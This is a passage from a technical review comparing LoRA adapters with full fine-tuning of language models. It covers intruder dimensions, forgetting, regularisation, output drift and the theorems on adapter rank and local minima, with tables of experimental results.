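Intruders seem to arise because LoRA concentrates its change in a few directions. Suppose the squared singular values of an update sum to 400. If full fine-tuning spreads the update evenly over 400 directions, each has a singular value of 1. If an adapter spreads it evenly over 16, each has a singular value of 5. If the largest singular value in the base matrix is 4, the adapter's directions can become the largest in the fine-tuned matrix, while full fine-tuning only slightly changes the existing ones.

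Xie and Alanwar turned this idea into a prediction for each matrix. From the singular values of the base weights, they calculate a threshold θ, the strength at which a randomly oriented new direction should become an intruder. If σ is the largest singular value of BA, the first intruder should appear when the trained adapter's strength is multiplied by:

s = θ / ((α/r) · σ)

A value below 1 means the adapter should already have created an intruder. The pair tested this on 18 adapters, most of them trained on MetaMathQA, by strengthening and weakening each one and recording when intruders appeared. The prediction was within a factor of two for 82% of the matrices, but guessing each adapter's median value for all its matrices did equally well, at 83%. The formula was more useful for telling matrices with intruders from those without. When one matrix of each kind was picked at random, it ranked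 the one with an intruder as more at risk 89% of the time.

In full fine-tuning, the strongest new direction typically reached less than 1% of the threshold. Among rank-256 adapters trained with the same recipe, the share of matrices with intruders ranged from none in OLMo-2-7B to 91% in Mistral-7B, so how often intruders appear depends heavily on the base model.

### Shrinking the intruders

To test whether intruders cause forgetting, Shuttleworth and colleagues edited the models after training. In each matrix with an intruder, they multiplied the largest intruder's singular value by λ, where λ = 1 leaves the matrix unchanged and λ = 0 removes that intruder. They then measured accuracy on the target task and forgetting (the rise in loss on text like the pretraining data). The table shows the percentage change in each for Llama-2-7B. A change of −28.2% in forgetting means the edit undid 28.2%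 of the forgetting.

| Training data | Rank | Accuracy, λ = 0.7 | Forgetting, λ = 0.7 | Accuracy, λ = 0.3 | Forgetting, λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMathQA | 16 | −2.7% | −28.2% | −15.0% | −46.5% |
| MetaMathQA | 64 | +0.3% | −14.2% | −5.8% | −29.1% |
| MetaMathQA | 256 | +0.5% | −15.5% | −0.1% | −33.3% |
| Magicoder | 16 | −0.1% | −13.2% | −1.6% | −37.5% |
| Magicoder | 64 | +0.3% | −4.3% | −5.0% | −12.7% |
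| Magicoder | 256 | −0.9% | −7.0% | −4.3% | −12.8% |

Shrinking the intruders by 30% reduced forgetting in every case, with almost no loss of accuracy except at rank 16 on mathematics. Shrinking them by 70% reduced forgetting further, but the rank-16 mathematics model lost 15% of its accuracy, so the intruders at that rank contribute to performance. The accuracy losses on code are too small to interpret, since 5% of a HumanEval score near 42% is only three or four problems.

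As a control on RoBERTa, the team shrank an original singular vector whose singular value was similar to the intruder's. Forgetting rose, so shrinking a large direction does not always reduce forgetting. However, shrinking an intruder also undoes part of the fine-tuning, which brings the model closer to the base model. A stricter control would shrink an equally large part of the adapter's change that is not an intruder.

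### Several fine-tunings in a row

In another experiment, Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on six classification tasks in sequence. After each task, they merged the adapter into the weights and started a new one. They then retested the model on all the tasks, retraining only its final classification layer for each.

LoRA and full fine-tuning did equally well on the first task. As training continued on later tasks, LoRA models lost their earlier abilities much faster than fully fine-tuned ones, and those with low ranks lost the most. Each task added new intruder dimensions to the LoRA models, while the fully fine-tuned model kept most of the base model's structure. The team recommends keeping a separate adapter for each task instead of merging successive adapters into one model.

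*VeFA* (2025), which proposes an alternative to LoRA, contains a hint of the same build-up in the larger RoBERTa-large. Three tasks trained from a model already fine-tuned on MNLI produced more intruders than three others. It also found that a layer can have a few intruders that carry a large change or many that carry a small one, so their number is only a rough guide to their effect.

### Simple features and familiar features

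*On the Simplicity-Similarity Tradeoff of LoRA and Full Fine-Tuning* (ICLR 2026) compares which features of the training data the two methods pick up. A feature is any pattern that helps to predict the right answer, and training examples often contain several. According to the paper, full fine-tuning has a strong simplicity bias and favours the simplest features whatever the task, while LoRA has a "similarity bias" and favours features that were already common in the pretraining data.

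In a set of word problems, the word "left" might nearly always signal subtraction. A model could learn that shortcut, or it could follow the events in the story, as much ordinary text requires. Full fine-tuning would tend to teach the shortcut, which fails on a problem about a car that turned left. LoRA would tend to use patterns the model already knows from ordinary text. That would help here, but it could hurt with a programming library that reverses a common convention, because the familiar pattern gives the wrong code.

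Biderman and colleagues suggest that low ranks do better on mathematics than on code because the mathematical material is more familiar to the model. A similarity bias would fit this explanation, but the OpenWebMath results are evidence against both ideas.

The unfamiliar directions that LoRA creates are consistent with a preference for familiar features, because each of these intruders is a mixture of existing directions and may combine features that the base model already had.

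### Which differences affect behaviour

The best causal evidence linking intruders to forgetting within LoRA models is that shrinking the intruders reduced forgetting. Xie and Alanwar tried the reverse by strengthening an adapter either only in matrices above the intruder threshold or only in those below it, with the same total change. They measured perplexity, a score for prediction error, on Wikipedia text.

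On Mistral-7B, perplexity rose from 4.9 to 9,340 in the first case and to 39 in the second. The comparison is lopsided because 221 of the 224 matrices were above the threshold, and the second change went entirely into the other three. Qwen2.5-7B had a more even split, with 143 matrices above the threshold and 53 below, and its perplexity rose by 4.20 in the first case and 2.69 in the second. Which matrices are changed seems to matter, but probably much less than the Mistral result suggests.

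The overall strength of the update matters too. With its original settings, the rank-256 Mistral adapter raised perplexity by 4.71. Limiting α separately in each matrix, according to that matrix's threshold, reduced the rise to 1.77, and using one lower α for all matrices worked about as well. Halving the learning rate reduced the rise to 1.12 without hurting performance on GSM8K. Users may therefore be able to avoid the damage without finding intruders.

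Changes to the base model's own main directions can also cause forgetting. *SDC-LoRA* (2026) reduced this forgetting by weakening the gradients along those directions during training, while matching or improving scores on GSM8K and HumanEval.

Models usually forget more after full fine-tuning on a single task than after LoRA. Intruders cannot explain this difference, because full fine-tuning produces almost none. Shuttleworth and colleagues did not shrink the intruders in their experiment with six successive tasks, so the link between intruders and losses there is only a correlation. Across their Llama 2 models, the number of intruders had a rank correlation of 0.59 with forgetting (1 is a perfect match) but no statistically significant relationship with accuracy on the target task.

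The evidence connecting rank to learning is weaker. *Understanding LoRA Update Complexity Through Stable Rank* reports that performance falls once stable rank passes a threshold that varies with the task and model, but longer training also raises stable rank and could itself cause the drop. In the Python run, the rank of the full fine-tuning updates and the HumanEval score both rose as the model trained on more data, so the amount of training could again explain both changes.

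## Does the constraint act as a regulariser

LoRA might act as a regulariser because it limits how fine-tuning can change each layer. A rank-16 adapter responds to at most 16 directions in its input, so in a layer with 4,096 inputs it leaves the response to the other 4,080 directions unchanged. Full fine-tuning can change the response to all 4,096. If the model's general abilities depend mostly on directions the adapter does not affect, LoRA should forget less. If 16 directions are enough to fit the pattern that the training examples share but too few to fit the quirks of each one, it should also overfit less.

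The weak point in this argument is that rank limits the number of directions in a change, not its size. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (Liu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) approximates the forgetting caused by one layer as proportional to the average squared size of the change in the layer's output, ‖ΔWx‖², where ΔW is the change in the layer's weights and x is an input to that layer from the pretraining text. If those inputs were spread evenly over all directions, the average would depend only on the sum of the squared entries of ΔW, and a rank-16 change would do as much damage as a full-rank change of the same total size. Real inputs are not spread evenly, so the damage also depends on whether the change acts along directions in which inputs from ordinary text are large, and low rank does not prevent that.

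### How much each method forgot

Biderman and colleagues measured forgetting with three multiple-choice tests. In HellaSwag, the task is to choose the most plausible continuation of an everyday event. In WinoGrande, it is to identify what an ambiguous pronoun refers to. ARC-Challenge consists of grade-school science questions. The model's score depends only on the probabilities it gives to the options, not on any text it writes. The table shows average accuracy in percent after training, so a higher number means less forgetting. Guessing would score about 33%.

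| Training | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | LoRA rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, continued pretraining | 54.5 | 61.7 | 256 |
| Code, instruction tuning | 41.4 | 50.9 | 64 |
| Mathematics, continued pretraining | 61.3 | 61.6 | 256 |
| Mathematics, instruction tuning | 55.9 | 56.7 | 256 |

On code, full fine-tuning caused much more forgetting than LoRA. After instruction tuning, the fully fine-tuned model was only 8 points better than guessing, while the LoRA model was 18 points better. On mathematics, the two methods caused almost the same amount of forgetting. Forgetting generally increased with longer training and higher rank, and instruction tuning caused more of it than continued pretraining.

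These scores alone do not show that LoRA is a better way to train. In code instruction tuning, the rank-64 adapter kept more general ability but also learned less code, with a best HumanEval score of 41.7% against 49.7% for full fine-tuning. It may have forgotten less because it learned less. Biderman and colleagues make the same point, and ask whether LoRA forgets less when both methods have learned the same amount.

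### Forgetting at the same target score

To find out, they plotted each trained model as a point, with its target score on one axis and its score on the three general tests on the other. Models trained for different lengths of time form a curve for each method. If LoRA's curve shows more general ability at the same target score, LoRA offers a better trade-off. The answer depended on the dataset:

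- In continued pretraining on code, full fine-tuning had forgotten more at any HumanEval score that both methods reached. LoRA needed more tokens to reach those scores, and it never reached the highest ones.
- In instruction tuning on code, rank 256 matched full fine-tuning on HumanEval and forgot less.
- In continued pretraining on mathematics, the curves roughly overlapped at first. From 4 billion tokens on, full fine-tuning reached much higher GSM8K scores without forgetting more.
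- In instruction tuning on mathematics, the curves were close together, with full fine-tuning slightly ahead.

The team concludes, with caveats, that LoRA seems to offer the better trade-off for code, and full fine-tuning for mathematics. If low rank alone protected general abilities, it should have helped with both.

Each curve includes short training runs, so the plots also roughly test early stopping. On code, stopping full fine-tuning early did worse than LoRA. But the team chose learning rates by their scores on the target tasks, so the plots do not show how much earlier ability the model would have kept under full fine-tuning at a lower learning rate.

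### Weight decay and dropout

Biderman and colleagues also compared LoRA with two strengths each of two standard regularisers, using the programming instruction-tuning dataset. Weight decay shrinks all the weights slightly at each step, and attention dropout randomly ignores some of the connections between tokens during training. Models trained with either regulariser learned and forgot about as much as models trained with ordinary full fine-tuning, except that those with weight decay generally began to do worse at 8 and 16 epochs. LoRA at rank 256 learned as much as the others and forgot much less, while LoRA at rank 16 both learned and forgot less.

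The comparison is fair and LoRA does better, but the baselines are weak. Both were designed to prevent overfitting, not to keep a model close to its starting point. Weight decay pulls the weights towards zero rather than towards their pretrained values.

Low-rank adaptation has stronger rivals as a way to limit forgetting. Developers can mix old data into the new data (replay), add a penalty for moving away from the base model, or lower the learning rate. Biderman and colleagues mention replay as a common remedy, but they did not test any of the three as a remedy for forgetting.

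### A lower learning rate

Liu and colleagues tested the effect of the learning rate directly. They trained Llama-2-7B on MetaMathQA for one epoch, with full fine-tuning and with LoRA at ranks 16, 64 and 256. For each method, they tried four learning rates, saved checkpoints during training, and drew a Pareto frontier, which keeps only the models that no other model from the same method beats on both learning and forgetting.

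When the team kept only the learning rate with the best mathematics score for each method, LoRA learned less and forgot less, as in the 2024 trial. When they included every learning rate, full fine-tuning had the better trade-off between learning and forgetting. At a lower rate, it scored slightly below its best in mathematics but preserved more of the model's general ability, and it beat LoRA on both.

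They found the same on a GPT-2 model with 123 million parameters. Because they had pretrained this model themselves, they could measure forgetting as the rise in loss on held-out pretraining data instead of using benchmarks. For every LoRA checkpoint, some full fine-tuning checkpoint had forgotten less and learned at least as much. Higher ranks generally gave LoRA a better trade-off between learning and forgetting, whereas we would expect a worse one if low rank protected against forgetting.

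This result holds only when full fine-tuning uses the same optimiser as pretraining. With a different optimiser, full fine-tuning forgot more for the same amount of learning. The LoRA settings the team lists are all for mathematics, where full fine-tuning already had the better trade-off in the 2024 trial. The same test is still needed for code, where LoRA had its clearest advantage.

Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, studied supervised fine-tuning without LoRA and found that similar gains can come with very different amounts of forgetting. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on chemistry questions, tool use and bar exam questions, and measured nine kinds of prior ability, including code, mathematics and refusing harmful requests. On tool use, one run with a lower learning rate and smaller batches than another scored 1.03 points lower on the new task but 9.27 points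 higher on the prior abilities. On chemistry, choosing the settings by the new-task score alone, rather than by the sum of the new-task and prior-ability scores, raised the new-task score by 2.2 points and lowered the prior-ability score by 7.1.

Gentle settings did not always work. On the bar exam, the best compromise gained 23.3 points but lost 9.9 on prior abilities. Capping that loss at 2 points reduced the gain to 7.3. Some tasks may require changes that damage other abilities, at least with ordinary supervised training.

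Joshi and colleagues leave low-rank fine-tuning as an open question, so their results do not show which method is better. They do show that full fine-tuning can look much more destructive than it needs to be when a comparison uses the learning rate that scores highest on the new task. Stopping training sooner could not replace lowering the learning rate, because the severe forgetting began early.

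Their results also mean that the 2024 trial may have missed much of the forgetting under both methods. Most of the damage appeared in tests where the model had to write something, such as code, a worked solution or a refusal. Scores stayed comparatively stable on HellaSwag and WinoGrande, two of the three tests that Biderman and colleagues used. We can't tell whether tests of writing would have widened or narrowed LoRA's advantage.

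### Trials outside code and mathematics

Some trials have found that LoRA gave no protection against forgetting. *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) used both methods to teach new knowledge to the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. Across four tests, the model learned 549 questions and forgot 703 with full fine-tuning, and learned 551 and forgot 705 with LoRA. The setup was unusual, however, because the adapters covered only the attention layers and the researchers trained with plain gradient descent instead of Adam.

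*Teaching LLMs Brazilian Healthcare* (2026) trained Qwen2.5 on official clinical guidelines. On the larger of two training sets, LoRA lost 6.0 points on general benchmarks, compared with 4.7 for full fine-tuning, and also learned less of the medical material. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025) taught models single facts from very little data. LoRA and full fine-tuning both caused catastrophic forgetting on general questions and on GSM8K, even though the researchers reported LoRA at its best rank and α.

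These three trials show that LoRA does not always forget less. They do not overturn the code results from 2024, because they involve facts more than skills, and memorising facts may require different changes to the model than learning to program does.

### Replay and penalties

The Brazilian study also tested replay, by making half of the training text ordinary English web pages. On the smaller training set, this reduced the drop in general benchmark scores from 1.9 points to 1.4. The benefit shrank with more medical data, and replay made the model learn the medical material less well at both training set sizes. The researchers chose full fine-tuning without replay. The web pages were a stand-in for Qwen's real pretraining data, which might have worked better.

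Penalties seem more promising, and they can help LoRA too. Sliwa, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model on GSM8K with rank-16 adapters. Their method, LaLoRA, estimates how important each number in the adapter is to the model's general abilities, and then penalises changes to the important ones:

total loss = loss on the new task + λ · Σ importance · (change)²

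The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. The team estimated each parameter's importance by measuring how strongly the loss responded to it on one batch from each of three general datasets. They also tried a simpler L2 penalty, which treats all parameters as equally important. The scores are percentages averaged over three runs.

| Method | General tests | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Plain LoRA | 60.9 | 24.8 |
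| LoRA with a mild L2 penalty | 63.3 | 24.8 |
| LoRA with a strong L2 penalty | 65.7 | 18.4 |
| LaLoRA, set to favour general ability | 64.9 | 24.0 |
| LaLoRA, set to favour mathematics | 63.5 | 25.3 |

Plain LoRA forgot at least 4 points more than it needed to, since LaLoRA retained them while scoring only 0.8 points lower on GSM8K, a difference within the noise. Even the simple penalty recovered 2.4 points with no loss on GSM8K. The test somewhat favours LaLoRA, because the same three datasets supplied the importance estimates and measured forgetting. However, estimates from WinoGrande or ARC-Challenge alone also reduced forgetting on all three. Sliwa and colleagues did not include full fine-tuning, so we do not know whether it would do as well as LaLoRA with a similar penalty.

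### Adapters of the same size forget different amounts

If an adapter's small size were what protected the model from forgetting, adapters of equal size should cause about the same amount of forgetting. In *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?*, Li, Lu and Liu (2026) compared LoRA with five alternatives of roughly the same size. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on 20,000 examples each of mathematics and code, chose a learning rate for each method separately, and repeated each run three times. They measured forgetting as the rise in loss on encyclopedia text.

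LoRA forgot least in both code comparisons and in four of the six mathematics comparisons. After code training on Llama, for example, the loss rose by 0.011 nats per token with LoRA and by 0.043 with PiSSA, the variant that starts from the strongest directions in the base weights. PiSSA scored 40.5% on a stricter version of HumanEval and LoRA scored 37.0%, so PiSSA may have forgotten more partly because it learned more. But PiSSA also forgot more than LoRA in every comparison at the same size and learning rate.

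The exception was LoRA with the smallest adapters on Qwen. Tuning on mathematics selected a high learning rate for it, and it then forgot more than any of the other five methods. A small adapter trained at a high learning rate can evidently cause more forgetting than a larger one trained at a low rate.

Li and colleagues also tried to undo the forgetting by restoring the strongest directions of the base weights after training. On Llama, this removed about half of the rise in loss caused by the largest mathematics LoRA adapter, but it lowered accuracy by 27 points. On Qwen, it lowered accuracy by only about one point. Like the experiments that shrank intruder dimensions, these results show that much of the forgetting occurs in the strongest directions of the weights. The drop in accuracy on Llama also shows that some of what a model learns can be stored in those same directions.

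### One task after another

The largest published advantage for LoRA comes from a study of BERT, a small language model from 2018. In *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning*, Pandey (2026) trained BERT on four language-understanding tasks in a row and measured how far accuracy on each earlier task had fallen by the end. Over five runs, accuracy fell by an average of 19.9 points with full fine-tuning and 0.6 points with rank-8 LoRA. For a second model, RoBERTa, the corresponding figures were 24.2 and 1.7 points.

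Yet full fine-tuning produced the better BERT model, with a final accuracy averaging 64.5% over the four tasks, against 59.5% for LoRA. Adding back the accuracy lost to forgetting gives the averages just after training on each task, about 79% for full fine-tuning and 60% for LoRA. A model that always gave the most common answer would also average about 60% on these tests, so LoRA's low forgetting seems to reflect how little it had learned.

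This is probably because both methods used a learning rate of 0.00002, which is normal for full fine-tuning but far below what LoRA usually needs, and the adapters covered only the query and value matrices. Pandey also found that, even without LoRA, forgetting dropped sharply once more than about 95% of the weights were frozen. Pandey takes this as evidence that a frozen base gives later tasks a stable set of features to share, but slow learning would produce the same pattern.

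In the six-task experiment by Shuttleworth and colleagues, the model trained with LoRA learned the first task as well as the fully fine-tuned model, but then lost its earlier abilities faster. The two studies differ in other ways too, but together they suggest that LoRA's advantage in a sequence of tasks can disappear or reverse when the model learns the tasks well.

Pandey also tried elastic weight consolidation, which lets every weight change but penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks. In a separate set of runs, it reached the highest final accuracy of the three methods, 67.0%, while still forgetting 15.5 points. The method that forgot least was the least accurate, so forgetting alone would have been a poor basis for choosing among them.

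### Drift in what the model writes

Distance from the base model can mean a difference in weights or a difference in behaviour. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found that behaviour is the better guide to forgetting. They measured drift with the KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models give to the same possible outputs:

KL = Σ p(y) · log( p(y) / q(y) )

Here p is the base model, q is the fine-tuned model, and the sum runs over the possible outputs y. Suppose a problem has two correct solutions, and the base model gives each a probability of 0.5. If fine-tuning changes these to 0.6 and 0.4, the drift is 0.02 nats. If it changes them to 0.9 and 0.1, the drift is 0.51 nats, although the model is as accurate as before.

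The team measured drift only on prompts from the new task, so a developer can monitor it without knowing what the model might be forgetting. In a toy experiment, they trained a small network to recognise clothes and handwritten digits, then fine-tuned it only to tell odd digits from even ones. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an even digit, so the network could solve the task in many ways. Drift explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothes, compared with 34% to 58% for measures of how far the weights had moved. In language models with 3 billion parameters, drift explained 71% of the variation in forgetting.

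This explains the study's main finding, that models forgot much less with reinforcement learning than with supervised fine-tuning when both reached the same score on the new task. In reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own answers, so it tends to settle on a solution to which it already gave a high probability. Supervised fine-tuning moves it towards whatever the dataset contains. As a check, the team trained the toy network on supervised labels that were all correct and as close as possible to its existing predictions, and it forgot even less than with reinforcement learning.

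The relationship between drift and forgetting is weaker in other experiments. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a correlation of only 0.52 across several language models, methods and datasets, so drift accounts for about 27% of the variation in forgetting. The researchers estimated drift from just 100 examples, so noise may have weakened the correlation. Joshi and colleagues' results support the negative half of the claim, since none of their three measures of how far the weights moved during training distinguished the runs that forgot catastrophically from those that did not.

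LoRA restricts the weights directly, so on this account it should reduce forgetting only when it also keeps the model's outputs close to the base model's. There is some evidence that it does. A survey of LoRA variants by He and colleagues describes an instruction-tuning study in which LoRA changed token probabilities less than full fine-tuning did.

Biderman and colleagues measured the variety of answers by counting how many of 50 solutions to each HumanEval problem were different. Full fine-tuning produced fewer distinct solutions than the base model, and LoRA fell in between, for both correct and incorrect solutions. The team says the measure is crude, because two programs that differ only in a variable name count as distinct. Still, the result fits their earlier finding that full fine-tuning's lead over LoRA shrank when each model had many attempts at a problem, since repeated attempts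 help most when they differ. They also cite earlier work suggesting that LoRA could replace the penalty on drift that developers often add in reinforcement learning.

None of this shows that low rank reduces drift at a given level of skill. Shenfeld and colleagues did not include LoRA in their main experiments. Adding LoRA models to their plot of drift against accuracy would show whether restricting the weights has any effect that a lower learning rate would not.

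### Overfitting on small datasets

The evidence that LoRA limits overfitting is much weaker. On new problems from the target domain, the best LoRA models in the 2024 trial only matched full fine-tuning, even though some runs went through the instruction sets 16 times. O'Neill and colleagues also found no advantage for LoRA on their small customer datasets, but they trained for only one epoch, which gives a model little chance to overfit.

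LoRA's best-looking result is its lead of about 8 points over full fine-tuning on the smallest datasets in the 2022 comparison of language-understanding tasks. Full fine-tuning trailed largely because some runs failed to learn at all, which suggests unstable training rather than overfitting. LoRA's greater reliability is still a practical advantage for someone with 500 examples, but it is not regularisation in the textbook sense. The tasks in this comparison were also much simpler than programming or mathematics.

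The penalty experiments indirectly test whether plain LoRA was overfitting. GSM8K has only about 7,000 training problems, which makes overfitting a risk. If plain LoRA had been overfitting badly, a mild penalty should have raised its score on new problems. The L2 penalty left the score unchanged, and the best LaLoRA setting raised it by half a point, well within the noise. Overfitting therefore does not seem to have limited the adapter's score, though the experiments cannot show whether full fine-tuning would have overfitted on the same data.

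Aghajanyan and colleagues found only a correlation across tasks between low intrinsic dimension and less overfitting. Theorists have tried to turn the idea into a guarantee by proving bounds on how much worse a model can do on new data than on its training data.

Low rank seems to do little to stop a model from memorising a small dataset. At one bit per token, a thousand examples of 300 tokens each contain about 300,000 bits. At 2 bits per parameter, a rank-16 adapter for Llama-2-7B can store about 80 million bits, and even a rank-1 adapter can store 5 million. Both have far more capacity than they need to memorise every example, though a few epochs of training would use only a fraction of it. At rank 16, capacity becomes a limit only when the dataset is hundreds of times larger, and overfitting is usually a smaller concern with that much data.

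## What the theorems establish

Experiments with LoRA cover a limited set of models and datasets, so someone with a different model has to guess whether the results carry over. A theorem applies to every case that meets its assumptions. Researchers have proved theorems about whether a good low-rank adapter exists, whether training finds it, and how well it performs on new examples. Many of these theorems assume a much simpler model than a real transformer, and the ranks and dataset sizes they require are often far from the ones people use.

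### What an adapter can represent

Zeng and Lee (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Low-Rank Adaptation*, worked out what adapter rank is enough to turn one network into another. In their simplest case, the frozen model multiplies its input by L invertible matrices in turn, and the target is a single matrix. Let E be the difference between the target and the product of the frozen matrices. With a rank-R adapter on every frozen matrix, the smallest possible error is the (RL + 1)th singular value of E. The ranks add up across layers, so rank-4 adapters on ten layers can exactly correct a difference of rank 40.

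Real networks have nonlinear steps between their matrices. In the fully connected networks that Zeng and Lee studied, this step is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. They get around it by also training the biases, the constants that each layer adds. If the inputs are bounded, large enough biases keep every number positive, so ReLU has no effect and several layers together act like one matrix. A group of frozen layers can then copy each layer of the target. An exact copy exists when:

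rank ≥ width × (depth of target / depth of frozen model)

By this formula, rank-256 adapters are enough for a frozen network with 32 layers of width 4,096 to copy any two-layer network of the same width. For a 32-layer target, the required rank is 4,096, which is full rank and so doesn't restrict the weight updates.

The result holds even if the frozen weights are random, so it doesn't account for any benefit LoRA gets from pretraining. In the two-layer example, the adapters have 67 million parameters and the target's matrices have 34 million, so the adapters are large enough to build the target from scratch.

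An adapter rank of half the embedding width is enough for a transformer to match a target transformer of the same size. Half is enough because attention multiplies the query and key matrices together, so the ranks of their adapters add. At width 4,096, this rank is 2,048, and an adapter of that rank on a square matrix has as many parameters as the matrix itself. The proof leaves out skip connections, which real transformers rely on to carry each layer's input past the layer.

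These results don't show that rank 16 is too low. A rank of 2,048 is enough for any target, even one that has nothing in common with the base model, but fine-tuning starts from a model that can already do part of the task. Zeng and Lee also give a more precise condition, in which the rank must be at least half the largest "functionality gap", a measure of how many directions separate corresponding parts of the two models. If that gap were 32, rank 16 would be enough. But a model could write good Python with many different sets of weights, and nobody knows how small the gap is between the base model and the nearest of them.

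Their experiments used networks only 16 numbers wide, for which the formula gives a rank of 8. The error was close to zero at rank 8 and above, as predicted. At lower ranks in the ReLU networks, ordinary training produced better adapters than the proof's construction. In the linear networks, pretraining the frozen model on the target's data reduced the rank needed.

The transformer proof puts nearly all the adapters on attention matrices, and Zeng and Lee take this as support for adapting attention alone. But Thinking Machines Lab found that attention-only adapters do clearly worse than MLP adapters of similar size at the ranks people use. Both results can hold, because an arrangement that works at rank 2,048 can still be a poor choice at rank 16.

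### The kernel view of training

Even if a good adapter exists, training may stop at a bad local minimum, where every small change raises the loss although a much better solution exists elsewhere. LoRA can create such minima because it multiplies two trainable matrices.

Much of the theory avoids the complexity of a real network by assuming that fine-tuning changes the weights only slightly. The output then changes roughly in proportion to the weights:

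new output ≈ old output + ⟨G, ΔW⟩

Here G is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights, calculated once from the base model, and the brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Researchers call this the kernel view because what the model learns depends only on the dot products between the gradients of different examples. Thinking Machines Lab used the same dot products to explain why MLP adapters matter. *LoRA Training in the NTK Regime has No Spurious Local Minima* (Jang, Lee and Ryu, 2024) cites experiments in which the approximation holds for many language tasks but not all.

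Under this approximation, full fine-tuning has no bad local minima. Jang and colleagues studied whether the same is true of LoRA. With N training examples and K outputs for each, the training loss depends on the weight change ΔW only through KN numbers. Many different weight changes produce the same KN numbers, and the proof repeatedly replaces one with another of lower rank until the rank r satisfies r(r + 1)/2 ≤ KN. Therefore, a best solution exists with rank at most about √(2KN).

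Their main theorem concerns adapters of slightly higher rank, where r(r + 1)/2 is greater than KN. If one adds a tiny random term to the loss, such an adapter almost surely has no bad local minima. Ordinary training adds no such term, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply, but it suggests that bad minima would be a rare coincidence.

People often summarise the condition as a rank of about √N, which is 316 for 100,000 examples. The exact condition gives a rank of 447 when each example has one output. The table compares these thresholds with lower ranks that did well in the trials described earlier.

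| Training examples | √N | Exact threshold, one output | Result at a lower rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 71 | 100 | Rank 64 typically achieved 98% of full fine-tuning's improvement in loss |
| 100,000 | 316 | 447 | Rank 128 came within 0.4 points of full fine-tuning on GSM8K |
| 395,000 | 628 | 889 | Rank 64 came within 1.8 points of full fine-tuning on GSM8K |

The theorem only identifies ranks that are high enough, so lower ranks can succeed without contradicting it. The thresholds in the table are much too low for a language model because they are calculated for one output. That is enough for a yes-or-no question, but Llama 2 picks each token from 32,000 possible tokens. With K = 32,000 and 100,000 examples of a single token each, the threshold is about 80,000, far above the full rank of 4,096.

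Jang and colleagues tested the theorem on linearised versions of RoBERTa-base with 32 training examples and two labels, where the theorem's threshold was rank 11. Their runs all reached the same loss, but those with lower ranks took longer. They suspect that a low rank creates flat regions in which training slows down. The theorem puts no limit on how long training takes, which is a serious gap because real runs often stop after a few epochs.

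### Dropping the approximation

The mathematics behind these results is older than LoRA. In signal processing, "matrix sensing" means recovering a low-rank matrix from a limited number of linear measurements. Li and colleagues point out that applying LoRA to a single linear layer is the same problem. The main difference is that matrix sensing assumes the unknown matrix has low rank, while it is disputed whether this holds for a language model learning to program.

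In *How Finite-Rank Bottlenecks Shape the Low-Rank Adaptation Landscape*, Nguyen-Chi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) derived a rank limit without linearising the model. If everything except one matrix is frozen, a change to that matrix affects the fit to the training data only through how it transforms the inputs the matrix receives. Two changes that transform those inputs identically fit the data equally well, so one can choose the change with the lower rank. At least one best solution then has a rank r for which r(r + 1)/2 is at most the number of outputs multiplied by the number of independent directions in the inputs.

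For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix whose inputs vary in every direction, this limit allows ranks up to 5,792. It rules out nothing, because a matrix of that size cannot have rank above 4,096. The team proves tighter limits for attention but does not exclude bad local minima.

Kim, Kim and Ryu (2025), in *LoRA Training Provably Converges to a Low-Rank Global Minimum*, also avoid linearisation, but they make stronger assumptions about the loss:

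- Weight decay on A and B is equivalent to a penalty on the sum of the singular values of BA. With the same penalty, full fine-tuning must have a best solution whose rank, r*, is no higher than the adapter's rank r.
- Around that solution, the loss must curve upwards when one considers only low-rank changes. The constant α is a lower limit on this curvature, and β is an upper limit.

If 2α is greater than β, training can settle near the best solution only at points that are equally good. Kim and colleagues expect that most practical cases will not meet this condition. In those cases, training can also settle on a bad solution, but that solution must use all r directions and lie far from the best one. Its smallest singular value must be at least 2α/β times its r*-th singular value.

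On a sentiment task with RoBERTa-base, they estimated that β was about eight times α at rank 8, so the eighth singular value of a bad solution would be at least a quarter of the r*-th. A user could notice such a solution from its large weights and high rank, which is why the team says LoRA "fails loudly".

Standard LoRA should usually avoid these solutions, because BA starts at zero and weight decay favours low rank. In the sentiment experiment, training from zero found a good solution. Training from large random values got stuck at one of the solutions to be avoided, with high rank, large weights and poor accuracy, but training from smaller random values did not.

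The assumptions become less plausible as the rank rises. The estimated ratio of β to α was 8.0 at rank 8, 18.7 at rank 16 and 321 at rank 32. At rank 64, α was negative, so the theorem did not apply. LoRA's best results on code and mathematics mostly came from ranks of 64 to 256. The estimates also rest on 1,000 random samples, which could have missed worse cases at the lower ranks.

The solutions in these experiments had low rank largely because of the weight decay penalty. Without weight decay, the best solution for the sentiment task had rank 749 out of a possible 768. A weight decay of 0.001 reduced the rank to 107, and 0.005 reduced it to 5. A strong enough penalty will always favour a low-rank solution, but that solution may do worse on the task than ordinary full fine-tuning. The theorem compares LoRA only with full fine-tuning under the same penalty.

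On code and mathematics, models trained with LoRA kept improving but ended some points below those trained with full fine-tuning, which did not look like a loud failure. Slow training or a lack of capacity fits this pattern better than a bad local minimum. The JD team's analysis of signal and drift is more relevant to speed than the theorems of Jang and Kim, because it concerns individual training steps rather than where training ends.

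### How fewer bits lead to a smaller gap

If 1,000 people guess the answers to ten true-or-false questions, one of them will probably get all ten right by luck. That person's score is a poor guide to how they would do on the next ten. Fine-tuning carries a similar risk, because it uses training scores to pick one adapter out of a huge number.

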